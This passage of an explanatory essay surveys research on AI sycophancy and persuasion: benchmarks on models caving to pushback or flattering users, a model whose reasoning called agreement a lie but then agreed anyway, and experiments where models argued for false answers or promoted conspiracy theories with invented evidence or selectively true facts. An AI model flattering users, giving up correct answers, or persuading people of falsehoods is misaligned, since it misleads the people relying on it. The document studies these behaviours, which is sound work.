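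This difference weakens the comparison in one respect. A stag must know how roaring correlates with strength before he can learn anything from a roar, whereas an English speaker can understand a new sentence at once. But understanding a sentence doesn't give someone a reason to believe it. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays in 2025. It called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. She understood the praise, but nothing in the essay could have affected it, so it carried no information about the essay's quality, even if the essay was stunning. The fact-change test would detect this whichever side is right about meaning, because experimenters only need to sort the replies as favourable or unfavourable.

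Another difference is that a model need not gain anything. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that "sycophancy" traditionally implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human motive. That is a good reason not to infer motives from a model's flattery. Motive matters less for the comparison with selection, since an anglerfish's lure spreads whether or not the fish has any aim. Highly rated answers likewise become more common whether or not the model benefits. This difference doesn't affect the tests, because none of them measures the sender's gain.

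Developers also reward accuracy, which weakens the comparison more. They can score a program by running tests on it, or a proof by having a computer check each step. This training selects an answer for being correct, not for its effect on anyone. By the biological definition, such an answer is closer to a cue than a signal, although it may be more useful than most signals. OpenAI says that it rewards correctness, helpfulness and safety as well as whether users like an answer, so all of these may shape a single reply. The fact-change test is still needed to show whether the reply depends on the facts.

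People also learn within a lifetime, so manipulation may wear off faster than it would in animals. A user who catches an assistant praising a bad plan can be more careful the next day. But assistants change quickly too. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who had learned how far to trust the old version had no warning that the new one was different. Tests of a model's output still work if users learn, provided researchers repeat them for each version. Experiments on how people respond to advice are more likely to go out of date, since a message that persuades a new user may not persuade an experienced one.

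## Does the answer change with the facts or with the user's opinion?

In most current models, the answer changes with both the facts and the user's opinion. Models released in 2026 still abandon correct answers when users disagree, although how often depends heavily on the model, the questions and the length of the conversation. Some of this change may be reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. There is some evidence that making a model resist its users makes it resist good corrections too.

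### Running both tests

Suppose the woman's bakery would earn $3,000 a month before rent. Her plan is sound if the rent is $2,000 and unsound if it is $4,000. An experimenter writes one prompt for each rent, then makes three versions of each. She sounds confident in one, doubtful in another, and gives no opinion in the third. The experimenter runs every prompt 100 times and counts the replies that call the plan sound. With invented figures, the results might be:

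| | She is confident | She gives no opinion | She is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent $2,000 (plan is sound) | 98 | 95 | 70 |
| Rent $4,000 (plan is unsound) | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The fact-change test compares the rows. The difference is 0.58 when she is confident (0.98 − 0.40) and 0.66 when she is doubtful, for an average of 0.62. The opinion-change test compares the outer columns, where the difference is 0.28 at the low rent and 0.36 at the high rent, for an average of 0.32. The rent therefore affects the verdict about twice as much as her confidence or doubt does.

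The middle column shows that the owner's confidence raises the number of times the assistant approves a ruinous plan from 10 to 40, and her doubt raises the number of times it rejects a sound one from 5 to 30. An experimenter who tested only the sound plan with a confident owner would have seen 98 correct answers out of 100.

An assistant that approves every plan gets a perfect score of 0 on the opinion-change test. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) accidentally trained a similar model, which gave the same answer to all their true-or-false questions after one training run. With the prompt used in training, users' opinions almost never changed its answer, so its measured sycophancy was close to zero even though it was right about half the time.

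Most benchmarks ask general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and researchers can't change the answers. They can get much of the same protection by using questions with different right answers and reporting accuracy as well as sycophancy. They also need to check that the model can answer the questions reliably, since a guessed answer may change for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. It then counts the model as sycophantic on a question if at least one wrong opinion changes its answer, so trying more opinions can raise the rate but not lower it.

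### Agreement on facts

A user's opinion can change a model's answer from right to wrong, or the reverse. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the first regressive sycophancy and the second progressive sycophancy, and concentrates on the first. Regressive sycophancy is the more obvious danger, but a benchmark in which users are always wrong can't distinguish a model that weighs their opinions sensibly from one that ignores them.

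*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often such claims swayed models on questions that combine text and pictures. The overall rate was about 44 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, between 40 and 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the measure, and between 17 and 24 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was about 1 per cent on one set of questions and more than 70 per cent on another. A single sycophancy rate for a model therefore means little without knowing which questions were used.

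### Giving way under pushback

Other tests challenge the model after it has answered. Yao and colleagues' test used a single objection, but a determined user can keep objecting for much longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently wrong. The simulated user opened with a question that contained a mistake, such as the belief that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. After each reply, it gave a new one-sentence argument, using one of 23 kinds of fallacy or plain disagreement, for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapsed" if it asserted the mistaken belief as a general truth. Half of the 200 questions involved factual mistakes and half involved stereotypes.

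| Model | Factual mistakes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For each model, the factual columns include 2 to 8 questions where the first reply lacked the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

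Few real users are as persistent or inventive as the simulated one. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed script of four follow-ups, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50 to 20 per cent. The table is better evidence of how far pressure can push a model than of how often this happens with real users. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position 44 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for plain disagreement.

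Some of these models write out their reasoning before they reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read it, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of DeepSeek's and Gemini's collapses on factual questions, and in half of Claude's. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were pleasing the user. Their evidence makes it unlikely that most collapses happened because the correct fact had dropped out of the model's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of why the models gave in. The simulated user was also never right, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that held firm would have accepted a valid objection.

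### Praise for a user's work

Praise is harder to score because a poem or a business plan has no single correct grade. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports results from Kirgis and colleagues, who had one model simulate users in 20-turn conversations. They rated the intensity of overt praise or sycophancy on a scale up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT and 1.98 through the programming interface that developers use. GPT-5 averaged about 0.8 in both. The newer model flattered users much less, but these ratings don't show whether the remaining praise was deserved.

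The fact-change test can work without a correct grade, because the experimenter needs to know only that one proof is worse than another. The experimenter could submit a proof, then submit it again with a serious error in the middle, and see whether the praise falls. For the opinion-change test, the experimenter could submit the same proof twice, with the user proud of it in one prompt and embarrassed by it in the other.

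### Personal matters with no answer key

Many people ask chatbots about their own lives. These questions may have no right answer, and the user's opinion is often implicit. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed ELEPHANT, a benchmark for these conversations. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

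Cheng and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 about 3,000 open-ended requests for advice that people had also answered. The models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies, compared with 22 per cent for people, and accepted the assumptions behind the question in 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top comment blamed the person posting, the models still sided with that person 42 per cent of the time. For example, one person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

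The comparison with human advice does not show that 76 per cent is too much validation, because strangers on the internet may be too blunt and a worried person may need reassurance. Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct either. The forum's verdicts are closer to a set of correct answers, though they reflect the standards of one online community.

Klem and Peters ran another part of the benchmark, which works more like the opinion-change test, on the newer models ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the person posting, and paired each with a version told by the other person. The model had to say only whether the narrator was at fault, and it counted as sycophantic if it cleared both narrators. The four companies' public websites generally produced more social sycophancy than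 their programming interfaces, but DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared both narrators in 82 per cent of pairs through the programming interface and 43 per cent on the website.

A model can clear both narrators without being inconsistent. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks in her own version whether she was wrong to go. A reasonable person might blame neither. A model that always clears the narrator also fails this test, even if it would clear anyone, while one that always blames the narrator passes. Changing the facts would help here too. The mother could leave either a full fridge or an empty one, and a useful adviser should be harder on her if it was empty.

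Models may also soften a judgement without reversing it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models concluded independently with what they told the user. The models often moved from partial agreement with an opinion to full agreement or to no position, but rarely from disagreement to full agreement. A benchmark that counts only complete reversals would miss most of these shifts.

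A model's results on one kind of sycophancy don't reliably predict its results on other kinds. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on their benchmark, but it had ranked as the most sycophantic on an earlier benchmark of factual questions.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

The main objection to the opinion-change test is that a user's opinion can be evidence. For example, the woman may know her street better than the assistant does.

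Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable change from sycophancy by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third person's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion given, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If models treat opinions purely as evidence, the user's should count about as much as the third person's, so any extra movement towards the user's opinion is sycophancy.

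They measured movement in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps small probabilities from distorting the results. If a model's estimate is 60 per cent when it is given the third person's opinion and 70 per cent when it is given the user's, the extra movement is 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.44. The tasks were to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

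The extra movement was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, 0.62 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.16 for one with 1 billion. These shifts would move an estimate of 50 per cent to about 52, 52, 65 and 76 per cent. GPT-4o mini's estimates moved by 0.40 when the user gave an opinion, but 0.32 of that also occurred when the opinion came from someone else, so a test without this control would have made the model look five times as sycophantic.

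Atwell and colleagues' second measure asks whether a model's probabilities fit together. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after learning E:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / P(E)

Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 0.5, and assigns E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. P(E) is then 0.45, so the probability of X given E should be 0.67. If the model answers 0.8 and the user's opinion raises that to 0.9, its error grows. If it answers 0.55 and the user's opinion raises that to 0.65, its error shrinks. The experiments showed this pattern in most models. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

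Both measures depend on assumptions that can fail:

- The user and the third person must be equally good sources. A user who took part in the conversation, for example, may have a better idea of how it will end.
- Mentioning a third person must not hint at the user's own view. Atwell and colleagues expect that it might, in which case the control hides some sycophancy.
- The second measure calculates the correct probability from E alone, leaving out the user's opinion. It therefore counts even a justified response to that opinion as a departure from the correct answer.
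- Probabilities that fit together can still be wrong. A model that starts with a false belief and updates it consistently gets a perfect score.

### Does resisting users mean resisting corrections?

Earlier work by Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed how preference training can amplify agreement with users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that users' approval explains only part of sycophancy. On this account, models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, which is usually helpful. Factual sycophancy happens when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

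One study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who had said it. The user's claim influenced the models more than the same claim from an ordinary third person, which agrees with Atwell and colleagues' results. But claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools influenced them far more than the user's did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

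*Talked Out of the Truth* reports a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash had a sycophancy rate of 31 per cent when a claim was stated plainly, but 12 per cent when it was stated as a belief. If the model mainly tended to flatter the user, one might expect the rate to be higher for beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistake had about the same effect on the answers in both cases. The models used the instruction to choose the better option in a separate points game, so they had not simply missed it.

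This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting these answers to whoever would read them. It is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because a habit that training selected for its effect on raters could persist when no rater is present, just as an anglerfish's lure looks like a worm whether or not a fish is nearby. The result also comes from short factual questions, so it doesn't rule out Tang and colleagues' explanation for what happens after many turns of emotional appeals.

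If deferring to users is part of a more general habit, a model that defers less may also learn less from good sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a mixture of questions, half of which the model had first got wrong. On that half, the user or source suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's 27 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 is therefore much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but also much harder to correct. Instructions not to be sycophantic made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Similarly, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, found that among 15 models, those that yielded more to a single user also yielded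 more to a group of three other AI agents.

Shapira and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to test whether the two habits share parts of the model. Each model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress sycophantic answers and how much it would disturb ordinary ones. They left the weights that mattered most to ordinary answers unchanged. From the rest, they set to zero the 1,000 whose removal they estimated would suppress sycophancy most.

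On new questions, Llama gave in to the user's influence 38 per cent of the time, down from 57 per cent. When users objected after it had answered, the rate fell from 85 to 49 per cent. Its scores on general tests of reading, knowledge and programming changed little. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect on sycophancy.

But the change also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was right and the model was wrong. After the change, a correct claim from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the right answer by about half as much in Llama and about three-quarters as much in Qwen. The researchers chose the weights without using any examples of reliable sources, so they had not aimed for this effect.

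They then repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. Between 30 and 39 per cent of the weights matched the original selection. By comparison, the overlap was 70 to 85 per cent when they used new examples of sycophancy, and about 1 per cent when they used examples of recalling facts. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore share some components in these models, and suppressing one risks suppressing the other. Most of the selected weights differed, so it may still be possible to separate the two. Nobody has yet shown whether they also share weights in the much larger models that most people use.

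The overlap may be limited to facts. Setting the weights to zero had no consistent effect on excessive praise or social sycophancy. For instance, Llama became more positive about users' mathematics and slightly less positive about their poems. So a fix for one kind of sycophancy may not affect the others.

### Training with a truth serum

Developers who have the correct answers can train a model to ignore users' mistakes. Mytsyk and colleagues tried to do this without correct answers, using the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

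In training, the "respondents" are a model's 64 replies to the same prompt, which includes a user's opinion. Each reply says whether a statement is true and what percentage of people would call it true. Suppose every reply predicts that 50 per cent will answer "false", and 60 per cent of the replies do. The "false" answers each score ln(0.60 / 0.50), or 0.18, and the "true" answers each score ln(0.40 / 0.50), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

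The idea is that an honest answer helps predict the other replies, while one that repeats the user's opinion does not. If all 64 replies repeat the user's opinion and predict that they will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores ln(1), which is zero. A reward for agreeing with the majority would have encouraged this repetition. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one when the group is large enough, but they did not prove that training on the score makes a model less sycophantic.

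The method reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 per cent, so the model had not just become less likely to change its answers, right or wrong. Without an opinion, accuracy fell by 2 points. In three of the four other small models, the method did not significantly reduce sycophancy on these questions. But in a test with repeated pushback, all five models held their position for longer, and the improvement was significant in three of them.

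It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score, even though that reward does not depend on the reply's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that it may have helped to tell the model, in the prompt, that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. They also tried two related scoring rules with a stronger theoretical guarantee of honesty in small groups, but neither significantly reduced sycophancy. A rule with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the truth serum. Their best guess is that rewarding rarer answers more reduces sycophancy.

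When correct answers are available, a model can instead be trained on examples in which the right answer stays the same whatever the user thinks. This reduced SmolLM3's answer changes to 1 per cent, using about one-eightieth of the computing power that the truth serum needed. The truth serum would be most useful for questions without an answer key, but the main test used questions that had one.

The sycophancy score in these experiments counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a low score could hide the loss of useful updating that Shapira and colleagues describe. The truth serum also rewards a model for reporting what it would otherwise have said, true or not. If the model has learned a popular myth, its honest answers will repeat it, and the training can reward those answers.

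## Do people follow a model more when it is right, and stop when it is wrong?

They do under some conditions. People stop trusting a model that is consistently wrong if someone tells them the right answers. Without that feedback, students in one set of experiments followed a consistently wrong model about as readily as one that was always right. People are also harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, but mainly when they are already confident of the truth.

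If people follow a model because its messages inform them, they should follow it less when it argues for something false, since its arguments should be worse and some people should notice. They should also respond less once the model proves unreliable, as the vervets did with a monkey that had a history of false alarms. A sender's truth advantage is how much more it persuades people when it argues for a true claim than for a false one.

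A single case of someone believing a false claim is weak evidence that a model moves people without informing them. A sensible person will accept a wrong answer from a source that is nearly always right, just as a vervet monkey will run from a recorded leopard alarm call. It would be stronger evidence if people responded the same way to a source that is always wrong as to one that is always right.

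### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made this comparison in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right. After this first round, each participant discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer even if it was false.

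In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

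In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students did not. Both experiments ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended with the question that each had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant therefore always argued for a false answer at the end. These are the shares of participants who switched to its answer after a conversation:

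| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants took account of the assistant's record only when they were given feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. About 40 per cent would have been expected to switch by chance on a question they were so unsure about, which makes it less alarming that 61 per cent followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times.

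The 67 per cent in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer, but they had good reason to. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, 45 per cent were wrong. Suppose a participant knew this and had seen the assistant get four answers out of four right. A common way to estimate its chance of being right next time is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5 in 6. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, then when they disagree the odds that she is right are

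(0.55 / 0.45) × (1/6) / (5/6) ≈ 0.24

That is a probability of about 20 per cent, so she should switch. If the assistant had been wrong four times out of four, her chance of being right would be 86 per cent by the same calculation, and she should keep her answer. Most participants with feedback acted in line with this calculation. Their mistake on the last question came from trusting a good record, and a receiver that uses information would sometimes make the same mistake.

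The participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally. In Experiment 3, those without feedback were less likely to accept false answers than true ones during the first four conversations, but resisting the false answers did not make them more sceptical at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The vervets may have had an easier task, since they could notice that no rival group appeared after a false call.

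Participants also did not learn from the feedback why the assistant was wrong. After Experiment 1, participants whose assistant was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them.

### Bare hints and human advisors

Half the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating that the correct answer was A or B. On the final question, 17 per cent of them switched, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. With feedback, 25 per cent followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6 per cent followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

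The record therefore mattered for hints too, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it mattered more in conversation. People may have learned whether the source's answers predicted the right ones, much as an animal learns to use a cue, without coming to trust the assistant personally.

Conversation did add something else. These figures come from the first four questions, for participants without feedback whose original answer differed from the assistant's:

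| | Assistant gave the true answer | Assistant gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% switched | 32% switched |
| Conversation | 81% switched | 48% switched |

Conversation added 56 percentage points to the effect of a true answer compared with a hint, but only 16 to the effect of a false one. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that a model's explanations inform people, although the explanations also gave false answers some extra influence.

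Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback, and each advisor's record was either perfect or half right. On the final question, 90 per cent followed the model if its record was perfect, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisors 65 per cent of the time.

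A good record helped the model but not the human advisors, which is odd because one might expect people to judge other people better than they judge machines. The human advisors' explanations may be the reason, since people may not give an advisor much credit for a right answer supported by a silly reason. Even when the human advisors had to argue for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the model. One advisor, for example, said that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

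More knowledgeable human advisors would presumably have done better, but the model's advantage does not depend on weak human competition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research policy issues in advance. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a control condition did, and AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This result does not show whether people's views became more accurate.

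Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults recruited online, but all of them got feedback, so the finding that people cannot judge a model without feedback comes entirely from the students. Nobody was paid for answering correctly, and each person had only five short conversations in one sitting. People might be more careful about a question that affects their savings. But the woman with the bakery plan would wait months to find out whether her assistant's advice was good, so she is more like the participants who got no feedback.

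### Does the truth persuade better?

To measure the truth advantage fairly, Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations of all four experiments with the final conversations of Experiments 1, 2 and 4, because in these, whether the model argued for the truth did not depend on its record. The model disagreed with the participant in 677 of these conversations. It succeeded in 81 per cent of those where it argued for a true answer and 71 per cent of those where it argued for a false one.

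The advantage grew with the participant's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50 per cent confidence to about 17 at 90 per cent. Nearly all of this increase came from people whose original answer was right. Over that range, the model's estimated success against them fell from 82 to 60 per cent, while its success against people who were wrong fell only from 83 to 77 per cent.

This makes sense if people detect a false argument by comparing it with what they know. People who are confident and right often know a fact that the argument contradicts. Those who are confident but wrong have less to support their answer, and those who have no idea cannot easily tell a good explanation from a bad one. But people mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where the truth advantage is smallest.

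Part of the advantage may come from the model rather than the listener. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned position mid-conversation. Across the experiments, models did this in 8 per cent of conversations where they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for the truth. They conceded most often, 54 per cent of the time, when they had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size on day 5 rather than day 9. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, but its dependence on confidence became stronger.

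The human advisors in Experiment 4 succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones. GPT-5's figures were 78 and 63 per cent. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but this difference could be due to chance. Humans did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, which suggests that they did better with true answers partly because they were poor at lying.

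### Persuaders who are paid to succeed

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. One group had human persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Another group had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's advice might not be helpful.

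| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude | 89% | 46% |
| Followed a human | 85% | 35% |
| Accuracy with Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Accuracy with a human | 78% | 62% |

The top two rows greatly overstate the advantage of truth, because people would usually have chosen the right answer anyway. Those who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. Compared with them, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15, so lying had slightly more effect.

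Accuracy also had more room to fall than to rise. Truthful arguments could help only on the 30 per cent of answers that would have been wrong, and the 12-point gain amounts to correcting about 41 per cent of those. The 15-point loss amounts to spoiling about 22 per cent of the answers that would have been right, so the truth again has an advantage by this measure. All three comparisons are correct, but only the last two account for what people would have done alone, so anyone claiming a truth advantage should state which comparison they are using.

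In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, people answered 75 per cent correctly on their own, 84 per cent with truthful persuasion and 58 per cent with deceptive persuasion.

Claude's influence faded during the quiz. At the start, quiz takers were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than to follow a human persuader, but this lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline was 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers, and there was no clear decline when it argued for right ones. After staying at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, quiz takers followed Claude 61 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent otherwise, while human persuaders saw no such drop.

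This may seem to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that people who resisted false answers without feedback went on trusting the assistant. The questions may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues included some questions that most people could answer for themselves, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil or Lassie Armstrong. Someone who knows the answer can tell that a persuader arguing for Lassie shouldn't be trusted. But a student who disagrees with the assistant about a hard physics question has reason to wonder which of them is mistaken. If so, people's own knowledge can replace feedback, but only where it is reliable. The analysis of what happened after people resisted was exploratory, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

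### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested claims that people care about more than quiz answers. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, initially rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. By the researchers' automated fact-check, 91 per cent of the theories in the first three studies were false.

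| Model and instructions | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was free to lie, arguing for the truth gave it no advantage on average. People also thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one arguing against it, so their sense of having learned something did not reliably indicate whether they had.

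In the version with safeguards removed, arguments against the theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 7 per cent that far, a difference the averages don't show. It may be easier to persuade someone that a false theory has some merit than to make them sure of it.

Corrections worked well. After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers revealed that it might have used false information, and another model rebutted its claims. In the version with safeguards removed, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. In a later study, the researchers also had a model correct the conversations that had argued against a theory, and those conversations kept their effect. People used the corrections selectively, which fits the quiz experiments, where the results depended on feedback. But the corrections came immediately,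 and few people misled outside an experiment are corrected.

The later study used four newer models, again free to invent evidence. These are the results when researchers told them to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations where it tried | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
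| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. This gives truth a large advantage in practice, but the advantage comes from what the model will say and does not show that people can tell truth from falsehood. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect, so persuasion did not require a high rate of false claims.

Arguing against the false theory changed what people would say publicly more than arguing for it did. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. The largest increase from arguments in favour was about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake.

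### How true statements can mislead

Instructing the model to use only accurate information reduced how much it raised belief in the theories by about two-thirds, for two reasons. In 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still tried to promote the theory, but its effect was 64 per cent of that of standard GPT-4o, which was free to invent evidence. The instruction did not noticeably weaken arguments against the theories. Costello and colleagues label this study exploratory, and its participants were a separate sample from those in the study without the instruction.

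Only 6 per cent of the model's supporting claims were now clearly false, so most of the remaining effect probably came from true statements selected to suggest a false conclusion. Some researchers call this paltering. A model promoting a theory about a secret government programme might truthfully mention that governments have run secret programmes before, but leave out the evidence that this one never existed.

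Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the bakery plan, three favourable and seven unfavourable. Each favourable fact is twice as likely to turn up if the plan is sound as if it is unsound, and each unfavourable fact is half as likely. The woman starts out thinking the plan has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If she hears all ten facts, the odds that it is sound become 2³ × (1/2)⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of 6 per cent. If the assistant tells her only the three favourable facts, and she doesn't realise that it has left anything out, everything she hears is still true, but the odds become 2³, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

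If she knew how the assistant chose its facts, she would give them little weight, because almost any plan has three good points. Unlike the assistant, the prosecutor in the earlier example had to report his full result, so the judge could at least interpret it correctly.

If the assistant can always find three good things to mention, its overall recommendation does not depend on the facts, even though each sentence does. Researchers would miss this problem if they checked the sentences one at a time, but would find it if they applied the fact-change test to the recommendation.

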